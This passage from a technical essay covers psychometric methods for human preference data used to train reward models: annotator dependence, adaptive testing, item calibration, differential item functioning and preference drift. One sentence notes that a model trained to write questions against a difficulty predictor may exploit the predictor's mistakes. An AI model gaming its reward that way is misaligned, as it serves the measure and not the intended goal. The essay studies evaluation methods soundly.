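Answers from the same session may also resemble each other. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked annoying turns of phrase in research papers. One found 5.6% of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on another day, with no trend within either batch.

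Language model judges can show similar effects when one prompt contains several questions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that models gave significantly different ratings on many criteria when asked about all of them together instead of one at a time. Asking each question in a separate prompt avoids this but costs more.

None of these studies measured how one comparison of AI responses affects the next. Some effects should cancel, as an annotator's severity does. If an excellent earlier response makes both current responses look worse by the same amount, it doesn't change the choice between them. A tendency to alternate between choosing the left and right responses doesn't cancel, although randomizing which response appears on each side turns it into noise.

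### Finding and correcting dependence

Yasuda and colleagues checked their physics test with the Q3 statistic, which comes from the psychometrician Wendy Yen. Q3 is the correlation between two questions' residuals across everyone who answered both. With 2,712 students, the estimate is very precise. In MultiPref, at most four people have answered both of any two comparisons, and a correlation based on four people has a standard error of about 0.6.

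Testlet models build the dependence into the test. A testlet is a group of questions that share material, such as a graph or a reading passage. The model adds a term γ, which is the same for all of one student's answers within a testlet:

log-odds of a right answer = a(θ − b + γ)

The more γ varies, the stronger the dependence. In preference data, the natural testlet is a prompt, but a γ that raises every response to the prompt equally would cancel in a comparison. It has to act on a difference between the responses, such as their length:

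log-odds of choosing A = r(A) − r(B) + γ × (length of A − length of B)

For example, an annotator may imagine that the person asking about boiled eggs is already at the stove, and so prefer the shorter response in every pair for that prompt. Chen and colleagues found that the weight a person gave to length changed between conversations, which suggests that such effects exist. Estimating how much γ varies requires several answers from the same annotator about the same prompt.

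Random effects need less overlap. The study of AI stories used the model

log-odds of preferring the reasoning model's story = β₀ + u + v

where u is specific to the pair of stories and v to the annotator. The analyst estimates how much u and v vary across the whole dataset, so each pair needs only a few annotators if each annotator judges many pairs.

Clustered standard errors require no model of the dependence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula for an average of n answers:

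clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers in the same cluster, and s̄ is the overall average. The variance increases when answers in the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of that average. In the example with 100 prompts, the second term is 1.5 times the first, which gives the design effect of 2.5.

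| Method | Overlap it needs | Usable with few people per pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 | Many people who answer the same two questions | No |
| Testlet model | Several answers per annotator about each prompt | Yes, if annotators judge several pairs per prompt |
| Random effects | Many answers per annotator | Yes |
| Clustered standard errors | Many prompts or annotators | Yes, but they correct only the uncertainty and not the scores |

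The right clusters depend on what the developer wants to know. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) shows that they also depend on how the data were sampled, and that unnecessary clustering can make standard errors much too large. If 40 annotators represent millions of future users, the developer should cluster by annotator. But if only the opinions of those 40 matter, the differences between them aren't sampling error.

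Sharing prompts can make comparisons between models more precise. In *Who Gets Named*, every model answered the same prompts, so the difficulty of a prompt affected all of them and largely canceled out when the models were compared. Multiplying the variance of those comparisons by the design effect would have raised it when it should have been lowered.

### Whether adaptive testing breaks the assumption

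Adaptive testing seems to violate local independence because each answer determines the next question. Mislevy and Chang (2000) examined this problem in *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?*, first released as a 1998 report.

Suppose everyone answers question 1. Students who get it wrong go on to question 2, which is easy, and those who get it right go on to question 3, which is hard. No student can get both question 1 and question 2 right, whatever their ability, but the product formula gives this outcome a positive probability.

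Mislevy and Chang's solution is to include the selection of questions in the probability:

P(questions and answers | θ) = P(each question | earlier answers), multiplied over all steps × P(each answer | θ, question), multiplied over all steps

The first factor doesn't depend on θ, because the computer chooses each question using only the earlier answers. It multiplies the likelihood by the same number for every θ, so it doesn't affect which θ fits best. Ines, who took the three-question adaptive test, would get the same ability estimate if a teacher had chosen the same questions in advance and she had given the same answers. The same is true for comparisons of AI responses, as long as the selection rule uses only the recorded answers.

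Deleting some of those answers can cause errors. Suppose abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and question 1 has difficulty 0. The students who go on to question 3 have an average ability of about 0.4. An analyst who discards the answers to question 1 and assumes these students are average will estimate question 3 to be about 0.4 easier than it is. A developer would make the same mistake by giving hard comparisons to the annotators who did well in a trial batch and then deleting that batch.

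Adaptive selection also distorts the usual checks for dependence. If only people who get question 1 wrong are given question 2, the answers to the two questions look related even when the model is correct. Van Rijn and colleagues correct for this by calculating how often each combination of answers should occur under the rule that assigns the questions. In simulations, their corrected check had an acceptable rate of false alarms, but the calculation quickly becomes complicated for more elaborate tests. The reliability figures in adaptive comparative judgement were wrong for a similar reason.

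Everything so far assumes that the model gives the right probability for each answer. If it leaves out a taste that affects the answers, the scores depend on which pairs the adaptive rule selects, as they did in the cycle of three responses. If an earlier question changes a later answer, the probability of that answer should also depend on the earlier question. Such effects would average out if the questions were in random order, but they may not under an adaptive rule, which chooses each question using the earlier answers.

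Suppose a rule compares each winner with a new response of equal quality and keeps the winner on the same side of the screen. If annotators choose the same side twice in a row only 43% of the time, winners will lose 57% of their next comparisons. The winners will look 0.28 points worse than equally good rivals, however many answers the developer collects.

Randomizing the sides would solve this particular problem. Sending the next comparison to a different annotator would also prevent effects that involve the response itself, such as boredom with a text the annotator has just read. But a developer who is measuring Jonas's taste has to send every question to Jonas. The developer can still put unrelated questions between related ones, and can give some users a fixed set of questions in random order to test whether the previous answer helps predict the next.

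## Whether item parameters hold for new prompts, groups and times

IRT also assumes that a question's difficulty and discrimination are the same for every respondent and on every occasion. Adaptive tests depend heavily on this, because people answer different questions and their results can be compared only through the questions' parameters. If the answers to a whole question bank leak and every question becomes half a unit easier, everyone who takes the test afterwards will seem half a unit more able than they are.

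### What a calibrated bank costs

Adaptive selection also magnifies errors in the parameters. Suppose that 100 questions all have a true discrimination of 1, but calibration estimated each with a standard error of 0.3. Selecting for information favors the questions with the highest estimates, and the top ten average about 1.5. Information grows with the square of the discrimination, so the test appears to collect more than twice as much information as it does, and the standard error reported for each respondent's score is about a third too small.

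Estimating item parameters accurately takes many answers. One answer provides at most 0.25 units of information about a Rasch question's difficulty, so a standard error of 0.25 takes at least 64 answers. At a dollar per answer, calibrating a bank of 500 comparisons this precisely would cost at least $32,000. Truong and Koyejo note that a new benchmark also needs a pilot sample before adaptive testing can begin.

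Preference data rarely contain 64 answers to the same comparison. Truong and Koyejo's data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) have 211,728 different prompts and 3,779 pairs of models, or about 56 prompts per pair, but hardly any repeated comparisons. An item bank would also go out of date quickly, since developers keep replacing the models that write the responses.

A developer who only wants to score responses doesn't need an item bank, because those scores are what the developer is trying to estimate. A bank matters for testing annotators or for measuring one user's taste with a few questions.

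### Predicting parameters from text

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, predict a question's difficulty from its wording. Their test-takers are 172 language models, and their questions are 217,268 items from 22 benchmark datasets. Ordinary calibration estimates each question's difficulty separately, so the work grows with the size of the question bank. Truong and colleagues instead fit one function that predicts difficulty from features of the question's text. The function can estimate a new question's difficulty before any model has answered it. They report that this method performs about as well as ordinary calibration with much less work.

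They also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty, with a reward that increases as the predicted difficulty gets closer to the requested one. The model could fill gaps in an item bank, but the reward doesn't use any test-taker's answers, so the model may learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

A reward model does much the same for comparisons. When it scores two new responses, the difference r(A) − r(B) is a predicted parameter of a comparison that nobody has answered. Prediction errors do more harm when they are related. Suppose a developer measures someone's taste with 20 well-matched comparisons, and the errors have a standard deviation of half a unit. If the errors are unrelated, they largely cancel, and the standard error of the trait estimate rises only from 0.45 to 0.46. If all 20 predictions are half a unit too low, the estimate is also half a unit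 off, however many such questions the person answers. Shared errors are most likely when the prompts are of a new kind or a new model has written the responses.

### Estimating people and questions together

Another option is to start without item parameters and learn about the people and the questions at the same time. In *Active Inference with People*, Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) begin with a wide distribution for each person's knowledge and each question's difficulty, and update both after every answer. They choose the question they expect to reduce uncertainty the most (the one with the highest expected information gain), and stop when the expected gain from every remaining question is small.

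In simulations, they compared expected information gain with Fisher information for banks of 15 and 45 questions, with 200 people answering ten questions each. Choosing questions by expected information gain significantly improved the difficulty estimates in the larger bank. One likely reason is that the 2,000 answers average 133 per question in the smaller bank but only 44 in the larger one, so many difficulties in the larger bank stay uncertain for longer. Unlike Fisher information, expected information gain also favors questions whose difficulty is still uncertain. In the smaller bank, everyone answers two thirds of the questions anyway, so the choice of criterion matters less.

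Gautheron and colleagues then tested 200 people online with 15 trivia questions that had not been calibrated beforehand. The adaptive test used 9.9 questions on average. Early participants answered almost all 15 because each answer still revealed a lot about the questions. Later participants needed fewer.

To check accuracy, the researchers replayed the method on the answers of people who had completed the whole set. With 9.6 questions per person, it kept 96% of the information from all 15, and its estimates explained 96% of the variance in the estimates from the full set. Part of that agreement is automatic, since both estimates are based on mostly the same answers. But the same number of randomly chosen questions provided less information, so the method's selection helped.

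The method measures early participants less accurately than later ones. Gautheron and colleagues therefore advise calibrating first if the results have consequences for the people tested, for example if a developer uses them to decide which annotators to keep.

In the experiment, 200 people also answered the same 15 questions. A developer could copy this with a small bank of shared comparisons. Forty-five comparisons with 44 answers each would cost about $2,000 but cover only 45 pairs of responses.

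### Differential item functioning

A question can have well-estimated parameters and still work differently in different groups. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF). It occurs when people from two groups have the same level of the latent trait but different chances of giving a particular answer.

Suppose the trait is how much someone likes a warm tone, and two groups have the same level, θ = 1. In one comparison, people choose between a chatty response that uses their first name and a formal one. The first group finds the first name friendly, and the comparison has a difficulty of 0. Many in the second group find it disrespectful from a stranger, so the difficulty for them is 1.5. With a discrimination of 1, 73% of the first group choose the chatty response but only 38% of the second. A developer who assumes a difficulty of 0 for everyone would conclude that the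 second group's level is −0.5 and that its members dislike warmth.

Adding comparisons that work the same way in both groups reduces the error. If the person also answers nine such comparisons of difficulty 0, the second group's estimated level is 0.83. With two, it is 0.46. Short adaptive tests are therefore more vulnerable to DIF than long fixed ones.

To look for DIF, an analyst compares people whose other answers indicate the same trait level, and adds a term for the group:

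log-odds of choosing the chatty response = a(θ − b) + d × group

where the group is 0 or 1 and d is the shift. Even if everyone's trait were known, detecting a shift of 0.5 with three standard errors would take about 340 people in each group, all answering the same comparison. A shift of 1.5 would take about 37. MultiPref has four annotators per comparison.

The test also needs some comparisons that work the same way in both groups. If every comparison in a translated questionnaire shifts by 0.5, the answers look exactly as if the second group's average trait were 0.5 lower, and no amount of data can separate the two explanations. This makes it hard to compare tastes across cultures, because the instructions themselves may change meaning. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another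 and practical to a third. Repeating questions won't reveal this, since each annotator can apply their own meaning consistently, but interviews about how people understood the instructions might. If people want different things, developers can personalize, but if people read the question differently, developers should rewrite it.

Adaptive selection could help find such comparisons. In their second experiment, Gautheron and colleagues looked for the history questions that best separated people with and without a college education, asking each person only five of 15. Their rule adds a bonus for questions on which the college-educated group appears to do better. In simulations with recorded answers, it found the best question up to about three times as often as asking all the questions equally often. But the rule is based on differences in the share of right answers, which may exist simply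 because college-educated people know more history. A search for DIF would have to compare people with equal knowledge.

### What PRISM can show about groups

PRISM is the obvious dataset to check for cultural differences. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each participant completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from an AI model, then held several conversations. Some could be about anything, while others had to be about the person's values or a controversial subject. In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening prompt, rated the responses of up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with their favourite. The dataset contains 68,371 ratings of responses from 21 models that were current in 2023.

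PRISM's British and American samples have 300 people each and match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The other 900 people come from 33 country-specific studies, about 27 per country, and the whole sample leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people. With 27 people, only very large shifts in item parameters could be detected, even if everyone answered the same questions. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so if people in Mexico gave higher ratings than people in Poland, they might have different tastes, use the scale differently, or have asked about easier subjects.

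In Raj's analysis, group labels explained little about how PRISM participants rated. This doesn't rule out DIF, because comparisons that favour different groups can offset each other. Comparisons on which groups have clear reasons to differ may also behave differently from everyday requests, as the content moderation questions in *Whose Preferences?* did. A better test would give the same few dozen comparisons to several hundred people in each of a few countries.

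### Repeated answers

A person's answers may also change over time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that 68% of answers were the same after three days, but that rate comes from only 75 comparisons, so its standard error is at least 5 percentage points.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of moral preferences. Participants read descriptions of two imaginary patients, who differed in features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children, and chose which should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the features shuffled. Of 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. An earlier study by an overlapping team, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), used the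 same kind of question in ten sessions over two weeks, but had fewer than 50 participants.

| Source | What people judged twice | Time between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which of two responses they preferred | Three days | Same side in 68% of 75 comparisons |
| Keswani and colleagues | Which patient should get a kidney | Minutes to two weeks | 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual one, depending on the comparison |
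| *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* | Nearly identical prompts and responses in PRISM | Within one study | Ratings differed by 15 points or more out of 100 in 20% of 683 pairs |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four conversations, first rated and then ranked, or the reverse | Minutes | Same favourite in 69% of trials |

The results of the two studies of choices are more similar than they look. Someone who gives their less usual answer 20% of the time will give the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. The least stable kidney comparisons were therefore about as stable as the comparisons of AI responses. The easiest kidney comparisons, in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, were the most stable.

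### Random inconsistency and drift

The Bradley-Terry model allows people to change their answers even when their preferences are stable. If one response scores one point higher than another, a person with stable preferences chooses it 73% of the time and gives the same answer when asked again 61% of the time. The model doesn't allow for drift, which is a lasting change in the scores or in the weights behind them.

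Random inconsistency lowers agreement equally after an hour and after a month, while drift lowers it more as time passes. Repeating comparisons at different intervals therefore helps to tell them apart, but a single repeat after three days can't. A developer would need roughly 400 repeated comparisons at each interval to distinguish 68% agreement within a session from 58% after a month. Agreement alone could miss the direction of the change, so the developer should also check whether the share of people who choose each response has moved.

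Keswani and colleagues found signs of both. They fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a rank correlation of −0.12). A model fitted to 60 answers is imprecise, so some disagreement would appear without any drift, but imprecision alone wouldn't make the disagreement grow with time.

The 153 least stable people were also the hardest to predict. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for them than for the 147 most stable people. The error rate for these 153 also rose with the number of comparisons since training, and the rise was significant for three of the four training sessions. Random inconsistency at a constant rate would not produce this rise, but growing carelessness could, just as drift could.

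More stable people also changed, tending to rely increasingly on the feature they considered most important. They may have become tired, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what they believed, in which case the developer should prefer their later ones. Their choices don't show which explanation is right.

Annotators' inconsistency can also be related to how harmful they rate prompts. In PluriHarms, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that the more inconsistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The paper concludes that inconsistency tends to go with more permissive judgements. Part of the link may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

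The best evidence over longer periods comes from Kirk and colleagues, who brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years. The share using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. Even so, 92% agreed that the description they had written in 2023 of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. People tend to say yes to a question like that, and 47% edited the text when given the chance, though mostly in small ways.

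Participants' choices between models are more informative. The researchers had trained one model on everyone's 2023 ratings and a second that also adapted to each person. Participants saw one response from each of four models without knowing which was which. They chose the personalized model 31.8% of the time, the shared one 28.5%, the original model 22.0%, and a model given a description of the user 17.7%. The advantage of the two trained models was about the same for emotional wellbeing, a subject the original study hadn't covered.

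Preferences from 2023 were therefore still useful in 2025, even for a new kind of prompt. But the trained models also wrote longer responses, and adjusting for length removed much of the shared model's advantage. The personalized model's lead over the shared one was small, perhaps because people differ little, because their individual tastes had changed, or because a few conversations are not enough to learn those tastes.

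If preferences do drift, developers can give recent answers more weight, but this reduces precision. If each answer counts 1% less than the next, the estimate is never more precise than one from about 199 equally weighted answers, however long collection continues. That loss isn't worthwhile if people are merely inconsistent. A less wasteful precaution is to repeat a few comparisons in every round and compare predictions with new answers. Gautheron and colleagues checked their predictions halfway through their experiments by grouping those with similar probabilities and measuring how often people answered correctly in each group.

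### Exposure control and rare topics

Without restrictions, an adaptive test overuses part of its question bank. Everyone who starts from an estimate of 0 gets the same first question, and highly discriminating questions come up often. Candidates can share these questions, which makes them easier for later candidates. Exposure control limits how often a question appears, for example by choosing each question at random from the five most informative. Content balancing reserves a share of the test for each topic, so that a mechanics test doesn't consist mostly of questions about falling objects. In Yasuda and colleagues' simulation of a physics test, the two restrictions together reduced accuracy.

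Neglecting a topic does more harm when measuring preferences than in testing, although leaked items matter less. Suppose that a reward model has a single weight for brevity, but people prefer brief answers about cooking and detailed ones about medicines, so the correct weight is 1 for cooking and −1 for medicines. Cooking responses in the pool differ by two units of length and medical ones by one. At a weight of 1, a cooking comparison provides 0.42 units of information about the weight and a medical one 0.20, so a rule that picks the most informative comparison selects only cooking. The reward model then predicts that 73% of people will prefer the briefer medical answer, when only 27% do.

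A quota of medical comparisons would expose the mistake. In just 30 of them, the developer would expect the briefer answer to be chosen about 22 times but would see it chosen about 8 times. The developer could then give medical prompts their own weight. Reserving a tenth of all comparisons for medicine would reduce the information about the shared weight by only 5%.

PRISM used a similar restriction when it asked people to discuss their values and controversial subjects, which they might not have raised unprompted. A less strict alternative is to add a bonus for neglected topics to the selection rule. Gautheron and colleagues instead penalized questions that take long to answer, but this saved only about 0.6 seconds per question, with an uncertainty of about 0.6 seconds.

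Quotas protect only the topics that a developer lists. Some comparisons within each topic should also be chosen at random, because a rule that selects for large differences in length will keep choosing unusual pairs. Answers about over-represented topics then need weighting, as do answers from over-represented groups.
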